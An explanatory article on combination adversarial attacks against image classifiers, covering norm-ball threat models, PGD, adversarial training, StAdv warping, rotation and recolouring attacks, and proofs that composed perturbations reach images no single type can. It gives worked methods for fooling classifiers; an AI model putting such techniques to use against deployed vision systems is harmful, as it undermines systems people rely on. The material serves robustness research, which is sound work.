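# Combination attacks with low perceptual distortion on image classifiers, and the limits of norm-ball threat models

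## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and norm balls

An image classifier is a program that identifies what is in a picture, such as a horse or a truck. Modern classifiers are neural networks. They perform as well as people on some recognition tasks, but an attacker can often fool them with a change that a person would barely notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A combination attack produces one by applying two or more kinds of slight change to the same picture, such as faint noise and a small warp.

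Most research on adversarial examples has studied only added noise, and has defined a "slight" change as one that keeps the pixel values within a set distance of the originals. Warps, rotations and colour shifts can look just as slight while changing the pixel values much more. A classifier that resists small pixel changes may therefore have little protection against these transformations.

### What a classifier computes

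The program receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel is one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and 10,000 of the images are the test set. The usual version of ImageNet contains more than a million ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes.

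The network turns the list into one score per class and outputs the highest-scoring class. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same calculus to find changes to the picture that increase the loss while the weights stay fixed.

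This almost always works against a network not trained to resist it. In late 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 94.78% of test images correctly, but 0.00% after an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 steps.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an existing picture. Most papers, including those on combination attacks, start from a picture that the classifier classifies correctly and limit how the attacker may change it.

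### Threat models

A threat model is the set of changed images that an attacker may produce from a given image. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace a horse with a truck, and the exercise would be pointless. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) writes the threat model as a function t that takes a set of images and returns a set of images. For a single image x, t(x) contains every image the attacker may submit in its place. The function takes sets so that the output of one threat model can be the input of the next, which combination attacks require.

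An attack A picks one picture A(x) from t(x). It succeeds if the classifier labels A(x) differently from x. The natural approach is to search t(x) for the picture with the highest loss.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. Jordan and colleagues assume white-box access, where the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients (how fast the loss changes as each input value changes). In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit pictures and read the answers. White-box access gives the attacker a large advantage, perhaps an unrealistic one, but a defence that survives it does not depend on keeping the network secret. Jordan and colleagues also count any wrong label as a success. Gilmer and colleagues call such an attack untargeted, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label.

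### Four ways to measure a pixel change

Suppose a greyscale image has three pixels with values (100, 150, 200). One attacker changes it to (103, 150, 196), a difference of (3, 0, −4). Another changes it to (104, 154, 204), a difference of (4, 4, 4). The sizes of the two changes under four common measures are as follows.

| Measure | What it computes | (3, 0, −4) | (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that changed | 2 | 3 |
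| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 7 | 12 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | about 6.9 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | 4 |

An Lp norm, such as L1 or L2, is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p. L-infinity is the limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, though researchers usually group it with the others. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers default to p = 1, 2 or infinity without examining how the choice affects the resulting changes.

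A norm ball is the set of all images whose difference from the original, by one of these measures, is at most a fixed bound. The L-infinity ball is a cube, because each value can change by up to the bound regardless of how the others change. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, so each value can move by up to 8 of the original 255 steps, or about 3% of the range, in either direction. For the three-pixel image, the values can lie anywhere in 92–108, 142–158 and 192–208.

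RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models under an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and also under an L2 bound of 0.5, and neither ball contains the other. Both bounds apply to pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the L2 bound. An L2 attacker may instead change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the L-infinity bound forbids.

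*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, takes its perturbation bounds, including 8/255, from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. Duhme and colleagues think authors often set the bound arbitrarily and justify it by looking at some examples. The 8/255 bound is still in use, for example as the default in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

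Researchers use norm balls largely because they are convenient. If an attack moves an image outside an L-infinity ball, one line of code can bring it back by clipping each pixel value to its allowed interval. There is no such simple step for the set of all images that look the same to a person because, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out, nobody can compute true perceptual distance efficiently. A fixed bound also lets groups that test against the same ball rank their models against each other. Because the ball has a simple geometry, researchers can also prove for some networks that no image within it changes the network's answer, whatever method an attacker uses.

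### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack on which most of the others build. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It repeats one update:

```
new image = project( current image + step size × sign(gradient of the loss) )
```

Suppose the original image is (100, 150, 200), the bound is 8 and the step size is 2. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, say (107, 145, 199). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss there and gets (0.4, −1.3, 0.02), so the loss rises if the first and third values go up and the second goes down. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so each value moves by 2, giving (109, 143, 201). The first value is now outside its allowed interval of 92–108, so the projection clips it to 108. The attacker then computes the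 gradient at the new image, (108, 143, 201), and takes the next step.

The third pixel changed as much as the second even though its gradient was tiny. This makes sense within a cube because each value has its own limit, so changing one less doesn't let the others change more.

PGD may not find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many local maxima and each run climbs only toward a nearby one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had almost equal loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

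### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack to build a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of  [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
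```

δ is the change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the trainer's problem is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of training pictures with PGD, updates the weights on the attacked pictures, and then attacks the next batch using the updated network. A classical theorem implies that these updates move the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not quite hold for real networks, but the loss still fell steadily.

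For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a bound of 8. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. The strength of the training attack mattered, because networks trained against a one-step attack withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Strong attacks take more computing time, however. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the now common ten-step attack makes each training iteration require nine times as much computation.

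The min-max form is attractive because a solution with small loss for every δ in S guarantees that no permitted attack can fool the network. However, the guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S, and a slightly rotated picture is normally far outside a small norm ball.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy strictly, as the share it labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run a particular attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. "Robust accuracy" normally means this reported figure. It is an upper bound on the strict quantity, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. Certification gives a lower bound,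 which is often very loose.

A model's robustness score depends on which attack is used. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one uses no gradients. RobustBench's copy of the Mądry network scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 45.8% originally measured with PGD.

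Even for the most robust models, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) analyses 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at the 8/255 bound. The most robust, by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced their method, reports a robust accuracy of 78.21% for the model under 50-step PGD.

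Bunzel focuses mainly on the loss of clean accuracy. The 98 models lose an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, at a bound of 4/255, the average loss is 8.5 points.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. It excludes images the network already got wrong, so it differs from 100% minus robust accuracy. The Mądry network classified 87.3% of test images correctly without an attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The attack success rate was therefore (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or about 48%, while 54% of all test images were misclassified.

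### Small, unnoticed, or still the same thing

Papers on adversarial examples often fail to distinguish between three aims for the attacker's change, which are to have a small norm, to go unnoticed, and to preserve the true class, so that a picture of a horse still shows a horse. Gilmer and colleagues call changes that meet the second aim "indistinguishable" and those that meet the third "content-preserving". They object that much of the literature uses a norm as a proxy for perception without asking which of these two kinds of change a real attacker needs. Their example is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the picture or add a thick border, because his viewers won't mind a change they notice.

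A change that people cannot see also preserves the image's class, but a change can preserve the class and still be visible, as the boxing match shows. A small norm does not guarantee that a change is invisible or that it preserves the class, at least at the usual bound. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 73.71% robust accuracy, then collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong, all of them inside the 8/255 ball. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images. By the study's criterion, 727 no longer fitted their original label, and in 39% of those, most of the human raters made the same wrong guess as the network. Three raters is a small sample, but each did at least 21 points worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions of the same images, so careless labelling or low resolution cannot account for the result. The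 finding may not carry over to less robust networks, since attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to produce images that mislead people.

A change that people hardly see can also have a large norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation. The people who built the standard tools already knew about these limits. Mądry and colleagues named broader notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norms "necessary but not sufficient".

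Jordan and colleagues start from that gap. If people overlook a little noise, a small rotation or a small warp on its own, they probably also overlook a little of each together. This is a guess about human vision, and it could be wrong, since slight changes might add up to an obvious one. A classifier might handle each change separately and still fail on the combination. Jordan and colleagues therefore ask how the classifier and the look of the picture are affected when an attacker combines several slight changes of different kinds.

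## The perturbations that are combined: added noise, warping, rotation and recolouring

To combine different kinds of change, an attacker has to describe them all in the same form. Each kind is a formula that produces a new picture from the original and some adjustable numbers, called parameters. The threat model limits the parameters, and the attacker searches the permitted values for ones that fool the classifier. Jordan and colleagues point out that any transformation works if it is differentiable, which roughly means that one can calculate how a tiny change in a parameter affects every pixel.

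PGD then works much as before. The network's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the formula gives the effect of each parameter on each pixel. Multiplying the two and summing over all pixels gives the effect of the parameter on the loss. In the earlier PGD example, the gradient for the three pixels was (0.4, −1.3, 0.02). Suppose the attacker has only one parameter, an amount to add to all three pixels. The loss then changes at a rate of 0.4 − 1.3 + 0.02 = −0.88, so the attacker darkens the whole picture, even though brightening the first pixel alone would increase the loss.

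### Additive noise

An additive noise attack changes an image x to x + δ, where δ has one parameter for each colour channel of each pixel, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Each parameter changes its own pixel value one for one, so the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is the same as the gradient with respect to the pixels of x + δ.

Added noise has the same limit for every value, usually 8 steps, so the attacker can change an empty sky as much as the outline of an aeroplane. Jordan and colleagues consider noise most useful in flat regions, where warping has little effect. Noise is weaker than warping at edges, where neighbouring pixels can differ by far more than 8 steps. *TaFD* (2026), on defences against several families of attack, makes a related distinction between norm-bounded noise, which mainly alters fine texture, and spatial and colour attacks, which make large-scale changes that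 still look plausible.

### Flow attacks and StAdv

A flow attack changes where each pixel gets its colour from. For every pixel of the new image, the attacker chooses a horizontal and a vertical displacement, (Δu, Δv), and the pixel takes the colour at the displaced point in the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attack has 2,048 parameters. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard version, StAdv.

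The displaced point (u, v) usually falls between pixels, so the formula blends the four pixels around it. This is called bilinear interpolation:

```
new value = sum over the 4 neighbours q of
            x(q) × (1 − |u − u(q)|) × (1 − |v − v(q)|)
```

Here x(q) is the original value of neighbour q, and (u(q), v(q)) is its position. Suppose the four neighbours have the values 100 (top left), 200 (top right), 120 (bottom left) and 180 (bottom right). The attacker moves the sampling point of the top-left pixel 0.3 pixels right and 0.1 pixels down. The weights are then 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03, so the new value is 130.8. Moving the sampling point by less than a third of a pixel has changed the value by about 31 steps, nearly four times the usual L-infinity bound.

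Gradients pass through the formula because the value has a definite rate of change as the sampling point moves. With the same numbers, moving the point further right raises the value at a rate of 0.9 × (200 − 100) + 0.1 × (180 − 120) = 96 steps per pixel. The rate depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a tiny displacement has a large effect at an edge but gains the attacker almost nothing in a flat region, where the differences are close to zero.

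Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, had already used bilinear interpolation inside neural networks and shown how gradients reach the sampling coordinates. All colour channels move together, which keeps them aligned. The derivative jumps when the sampling point crosses into a new square of four pixels, and the method uses a sub-gradient there. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) criticises bilinear interpolation for passing on poor gradients, especially when the scale of an image changes a lot. The formula uses only four neighbouring pixels, so its gradient contains no information about more distant ones. This probably matters less for a flow attack, which moves each sampling point only slightly, than for the image alignment problems in that paper.

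If neighbouring pixels could move independently, the attacker would tear up the outlines in the picture. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a smoothness penalty, known as total variation, to the attacker's objective:

```
minimise over the flow:   L_adv + τ × L_flow

L_flow = sum over pixels p and their neighbours q of
         sqrt( (Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))² )
```

L_adv measures how far the score of the attacker's target class is below the highest other score, and it is zero once the target class scores highest. The weight τ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty applies only to differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so shifting the whole image adds no penalty, however large the shift. Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on displacement. Jordan and colleagues kept the penalty and added a limit of 1.6 pixels in each direction. Later papers often express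 the limit as 0.05 instead of in pixels. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), for example, tests at 0.05.

On two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, StAdv produced the chosen wrong label for 99.56% and 98.84% of images. When the same two architectures were adversarially trained with PGD inside the 8/255 ball, its success rates fell to 49% and 32%, compared with 21–23% and 14–15% for two attacks on pixel values. StAdv had no hard bound, so the comparison is somewhat uneven, but it suggests that training against noise gives limited protection from warping. Blurring the attacked images with a 3 by 3 average was also less effective than it had been against noise, restoring accuracy to only about 50% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who included the blur in the gradient calculation succeeded nearly every time.

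The flow vectors were largest near edges, as expected from the interpolation formula. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, although the picture contained other objects.

Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 online workers pairs of images, each an original beside its StAdv version, for two seconds per pair and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the attacked image in 47% of 2,740 judgements, where 50% would mean they could not tell. However, a warped picture can look realistic and still look different from the original. In a study reported in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, which used a 100-class subset of ImageNet, people judged whether the two pictures differed. They marked 17% of StAdv pairs as different at a bound of 0.05, and 37% at 0.1.

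### Rotation and translation

Rotation and translation also move the sampling points, but a single rule determines all the movements. The rule is a matrix with two rows and three columns:

```
u' = cos θ × u − sin θ × v + δu
v' = sin θ × u + cos θ × v + δv

matrix:  [ cos θ   −sin θ   δu ]
         [ sin θ    cos θ   δv ]
```

Positions are measured from the centre of the image. The matrix has six entries but only three free parameters, the angle θ and the two shifts. If all six entries were free, it could also stretch and slant the image. Jordan and colleagues permit rotation, translation and resizing.

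Jordan and colleagues limit rotations to 7.5 degrees. In a CIFAR-10 image, a rotation of that size moves a pixel at (15, 0), measured in pixels from the centre, to about (14.9, 2.0). The vertical movement alone exceeds the 1.6 pixels that their flow attack allows, so a rotation within the rotation limit can still be too large for the flow limit. A pixel 2 pixels from the centre moves by only about a quarter of a pixel. Because each pixel's movement depends on its distance from the centre, the attacker cannot use a rotation to concentrate the change on an object's outline.

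*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The paper describes these as relatively small changes, though a 30-degree tilt is easy to see. It used the same bilinear sampling, so the loss can be differentiated with respect to the angle and the shifts. Following these gradients often leads to a poor solution, because the loss has many local peaks of very different heights as the angle and the shifts vary, whereas the peaks that Mądry and colleagues found for noise were almost equally high.

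Rotating and shifting an image involves only three parameters (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), so the attacker can try many combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image, and found this much stronger than 200 steps of PGD. The grid search needs no access to the network's gradients, and it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93% to 3%. Jordan and colleagues searched with PGD, which left an ordinary network with 56% accuracy. Their much narrower angle limit must explain some of the difference, but PGD may also have missed rotations that would have worked.

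Newer networks remain sensitive to even smaller movements. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed state-of-the-art models' internal representations of about 40% of test images.

### One function for every colour

A recolouring attack leaves every pixel in place and applies the same function to every colour. For example, a greyscale picture might have two pixels with values (0.5, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Darkening it by 10% applies f(x) = 0.9x and gives (0.45, 0.72). The single factor 0.9 changes the pixels by 0.05 and 0.08, or about 13 and 20 of the 255 steps between black and white. An additive noise attack with the usual bound of 8 steps could not make either change. But it could darken one pixel and brighten another that started with the same value, which a recolouring attack cannot do because it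 must keep equal colours equal.

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) argue that people tolerate larger changes of this sort because objects keep their boundaries and shading. Their attack, ReColorAdv, uses a much more flexible function than darkening. It treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional cube, with axes such as red, green and blue, and places a regular lattice of points in the cube. The attacker chooses a new colour for each lattice point. A pixel whose colour lies between lattice points gets a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding points (trilinear interpolation). Closer points get more weight, as in the flow formula, but in three dimensions instead of two.

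For red, green and blue (RGB), the lattice has 25 points along each side, or 15,625 points in total. Each point has three numbers, which gives 46,875 parameters, far more than additive noise has on CIFAR-10. Many of these parameters have no effect on a given picture, because its 1,024 pixels can involve at most 8,192 lattice points, and pixels with similar colours share them. The gradient for a lattice point sums contributions from all the pixels near that colour, wherever they are in the picture, so the attacker can target a colour but not a location.

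Two restrictions keep the recolouring slight. The first limits how far each colour can move along each dimension, and clipping enforces it after every PGD step. In RGB the limit is 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps, three times the usual noise bound. The second is a smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.05:

```
L_smooth = sum over lattice points g and their neighbours h of
           length of [ (f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h) ]
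```

It has the same purpose as the penalty in StAdv, but the neighbours are similar colours instead of adjacent pixels. If the attacker lightens green, yellow-green should lighten too.

### The choice of colour space

The numbers that describe a colour depend on the colour space, so a bound of 0.1 permits different changes in different spaces. Distances in RGB match perceived differences poorly, and RGB mixes brightness with hue. Laidlaw and Feizi prefer CIELUV, which has one dimension for brightness (L) and two for the rest of the colour information (U and V). Distances in CIELUV roughly match the differences people see. In their comparison picture, the RGB attack leaves bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looks more natural.

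They rescale CIELUV to run from 0 to 1 and limit changes to 0.06 in each dimension. They describe this as a change of up to 6 in L and 3 in U and V, but their rescaling formula gives 12 for U and V. That makes the limit looser for U and V than for L, although they wanted it tighter because they think people notice changes in U and V more. The lattice has 16 points along the brightness dimension, L, and 32 along each of the others. With a finer brightness scale, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

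ReColorAdv alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9% when it recoloured images in RGB, and to 3.0% in CIELUV. The gap between the two colour spaces was wider for a network trained against additive noise, which kept 74.9% accuracy under the RGB attack and 50.6% under the CIELUV attack. Converting images to greyscale before classification did not help, since the attacker could still change their brightness.

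In a comparison of several colour spaces, some gave stronger attacks than CIELUV. An ordinary network kept 4.4% accuracy under the CIELUV attack, 2.6% in a space designed for video signals and 2.1% in a version of HSV, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and value (brightness). The conversion from RGB to HSV has abrupt jumps in its derivative, so Laidlaw and Feizi had to use an approximation for PGD. The better argument for CIELUV is how the pictures look, although the standard limit still allows changes that people often notice. In the study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, people marked 42% of ReColorAdv pairs as different at a bound of 0.06 and 75% at 0.12, compared with 39% for additive noise at 8/255.

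### Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Simpler recolouring attacks use a single number for the whole picture. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, define four of them:

```
hue:         new hue        = hue + δ
saturation:  new saturation = saturation × δ
brightness:  new value      = value + δ
contrast:    new value      = value × δ
```

The first two change HSV values and the others change RGB values, and the program clips any result that leaves the valid range. For the pixels (0.5, 0.8), a brightness change of −0.1 gives (0.4, 0.7). A contrast factor of 0.9 gives (0.45, 0.72), which is the same as applying the darkening rule above. Their brightness limit is 0.2 in either direction, or 51 of the 255 steps for every pixel.

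The hue limit is looser still. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and Hsiung and colleagues allow a shift of up to half a turn either way, which covers the entire wheel. A red truck may become cyan, an obvious change that still preserves the class, since most people would call it a truck. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, also aimed to preserve the class without keeping the change slight. They shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels together and left the value unchanged. Laidlaw and Feizi object that such attacks produce green skies and purple grass.

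Robustness tests still commonly use wide ranges of colour change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies random hue shifts across the whole colour wheel and saturation factors from 0.1, which is nearly grey, to 1.9. By changing only the hue, Hsiung and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network from 76.1% to 50.9%, and that of a network trained against L-infinity noise from 62.4% to 38.1%.

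The parameter counts below are for a CIFAR-10 image.

| Perturbation | Number of parameters | Typical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 3,072 | 8/255 per value |
| Flow (StAdv) | 2,048 | 1.6 pixels in each direction, plus a smoothness penalty |
| Rotation | 1 | 7.5, 10 or 30 degrees, depending on the paper |
| Translation | 2 | about 3 pixels in each direction |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv, RGB) | 46,875 | 0.1 per colour dimension, plus a smoothness penalty |
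| Recolouring (ReColorAdv, CIELUV) | 49,152 | 0.06 per colour dimension, plus a smoothness penalty |
| Hue | 1 | half a turn either way |
| Saturation | 1 | factor of 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | 1 | 0.2 either way |
| Contrast | 1 | factor of 0.7 to 1.3 |

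## How several perturbations are composed and optimised together

A combination attack lets the attacker choose from more images than any single type of perturbation does, but the search is harder because the attacker has to find good values for several types of parameter at once.

### Union and composition

Let t_noise(x) be the set of pictures that the noise attack can make from x, and t_flow(x) the set that the flow attack can make. An attacker who must pick one type has the union of the two sets. An attacker who may use both has their composition, which contains every permitted warp of every noisy picture:

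```
union:         t_noise(x) ∪ t_flow(x)
composition:   t_flow( t_noise(x) )
```

Jordan and colleagues call each type of perturbation a layer. They allow any number of layers, each with its own limits, so the full threat model is t_L ∘ … ∘ t_1, where t_1 acts first.

A composition of perturbation types can produce every image in their union, meaning every image that one type can produce alone, as long as each type is allowed to leave the image unchanged. An attacker who adds noise and then warps can produce any noise-only image by warping by zero pixels, and any warp-only image by adding zero noise. The usual bounds all allow this because they include zero noise, zero displacement, a contrast factor of 1 and so on. If the attack also required a brightening of at least 0.1, the attacker could never submit an image that had only been warped.

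Composing a perturbation type with itself achieves little. For example, noise of up to 8 steps followed by more noise of up to 8 steps is equivalent to noise of up to 16 steps. The types must differ for the composition to produce images that a looser bound on one type would not allow.

Jordan and colleagues hope that composing several small changes will approximate well the set of pictures that look the same to a person. A large enough norm ball would also cover that set, but it would include many badly damaged pictures. They also doubt that a search over pixel values would find the few pictures in the ball that are slight rotations of the original. If the angle is a parameter, the attacker can rotate the picture by changing one number.

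### One loss for several layers

The attack passes the picture through all the layers, gives the result to the network and computes a single loss. For noise followed by a warp, the procedure is:

```
repeat:
    x1 = x + δ                          (noise layer)
    x2 = x1 warped by the flow f        (flow layer)
    loss = L_adv(x2) + 0.05 × L_flow(f)
    compute the gradient of the loss for δ and for f
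    update δ and f at the same time
    clip δ to ±8 steps and f to ±1.6 pixels
```

The attacker tries to lower L_adv, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, or zero once the network gives a wrong label. L_flow is the smoothness penalty from StAdv. Once L_adv reaches zero, only this penalty remains, so further updates smooth the warp. Jordan and colleagues repeat the loop for at least 100 iterations and until the loss settles.

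To see how the layers interact, suppose a pixel has value 100, its right-hand neighbour has value 200, and a brighter pixel lowers the loss. The attacker has added 7 to the pixel and 3 to its neighbour, and has moved the pixel's sampling point 0.35 pixels to the right. The pixel's new value is 0.65 × 107 + 0.35 × 203 = 140.6. Each extra step of noise would raise this value by 0.65 if added to the pixel and by 0.35 if added to the neighbour. Moving the sampling point further right would raise it at a rate of 203 − 107 = 96 steps per pixel.

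All three changes help the attack, so the attacker makes them together. With a step size of 2 for noise and 0.1 for flow, the two noise values become 9 and 5, and the displacement becomes 0.45 pixels. If the limits are 8 for noise and 0.4 pixels for displacement, clipping reduces the 9 to 8 and the 0.45 to 0.4. The new pixel value is then 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 205 = 146.8. Each layer has its own limit, so a large warp does not reduce how much noise the attacker may add.

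The rates in this example, 0.65 and 96, differ because noise and displacement have different units. A step proportional to the gradient would be far too large for one or far too small for the other. Jordan and colleagues use Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

The example also shows why it helps to update the layers together. The noise on the neighbour affects the first pixel only because of the warp, and the gradient includes this effect. An attacker who finished the noise before starting the warp would have optimised the noise for the unwarped picture. Laidlaw and Feizi use the same joint procedure to combine ReColorAdv with noise and warping. To test a network, they run 300 updates and keep the picture with the lowest loss.

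Grid search over every combination of values soon takes too much computation. Ten values each for hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast give 100,000 combinations per picture. Hsiung and colleagues found that gradient steps from five starting points, with ten steps for each perturbation type, gave a stronger attack than their grid search with much less computation. However, Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradients work poorly for finding the most effective rotation, and combining rotation with other perturbations does not remove that problem.

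### A picture that neither noise nor warping can reach

Jordan and colleagues prove that noise and flow together can produce pictures that neither can produce alone. Suppose the noise bound is 8 steps, the flow bound is 0.4 pixels in each direction, and two pixels of a greyscale picture, p and q, both have value 100. Pixel p is in a flat area, where its eight neighbours all have values within 4 of its own. Pixel q is beside an edge, and its right-hand neighbour has value 200.

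Flow can hardly change p, because the new value is a weighted average of p and three neighbours that each differ from p by at most 4. When the sampling point moves 0.4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the neighbours have a total weight of 0.64, so the value changes by at most 0.64 × 4 = 2.56. The proof uses a simpler, looser limit of 2 × 0.4 × 4 = 3.2, still well below the 8 steps that noise can add. At q, by contrast, moving the sampling point 0.4 pixels to the right gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140, a change of 40.

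The attacker now adds 8 to p, warps q, and changes nothing else, which gives p = 108 and q = 140. Noise alone cannot produce this image because q has changed by more than 8, and flow alone cannot because it changes p by at most 3.2.

The same argument works for any noise bound δ and flow bound ε if the picture contains two suitable pixels:

```
flat pixel p:   largest difference from any of its 8 neighbours  <  δ / (2ε)   (here 10)
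edge pixel q:   largest difference from a pixel directly
                beside, above or below it                        >  δ / ε      (here 20)
```

Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 images, and every one contained at least one pixel of each kind.

The theorem as printed also allows the difference at q to equal δ/ε, but the argument fails in that case. If the difference is exactly 20, flow can change q by 0.4 × 20 = 8, and noise can make the same change. The inequality has to be strict, as it is in the lemma the theorem relies on.

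A bigger gap is that the proof covers flows of at most 1 pixel, while the experiments allow 1.6, which lets the sampling point pass the nearest neighbour. If p and all its immediate neighbours have value 100 but the next pixel to the right has value 200, moving the sampling point 1.6 pixels to the right gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 160, so flow can change this "flat" pixel by 60. The argument still works if every pixel within two places of p differs from it by less than 8, because an interpolated value lies between the values it blends. Any picture with a patch of plain sky or wall should contain such a pixel.

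The attacker needs to change only one pixel. Suppose one of p's neighbours has value 104. Moving p's sampling point 0.4 pixels towards it raises p's value from 100 to 101.6, and adding 8 gives 109.6. Noise alone can reach 108, and flow alone can reach no more than 103.2. Combining them therefore easily produces images that neither can produce alone. The two-pixel example mainly shows where each type is effective.

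### Noise and recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi prove a similar result for noise and a recolouring that multiplies every pixel by the same factor. With a noise bound of 0.03 and a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, an attacker can darken the earlier two-pixel picture (0.5, 0.8) by 10% to get (0.45, 0.72), then add 0.03 to the first pixel to get (0.48, 0.72).

Noise alone cannot do this, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which exceeds the noise bound of 0.03. A factor alone cannot do it either, because the second pixel requires a factor of 0.9, which would make the first pixel 0.45. In general, the proof works only if at least one pixel is brighter than the noise bound divided by the largest proportional change, which is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 here. If no pixel were brighter than that, noise alone could produce the same darkening.

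The theorem is stated for a set of starting pictures, but the proof covers only one. If the set also contained (0.48, 0.72), a noise attacker could start from that picture and change nothing. This doesn't affect an ordinary attack, which starts from a single picture.

The example does not apply directly to ReColorAdv, which can change different shades by different amounts. Its RGB version could turn 0.5 into 0.48 and 0.8 into 0.72 without any noise, since both changes are within its limit of 0.1. An example with two pixels of the same colour does work. The attacker can recolour (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.45) and then add noise to get (0.48, 0.45). ReColorAdv alone must keep the two pixels equal, and noise alone cannot change the second pixel by 0.05.

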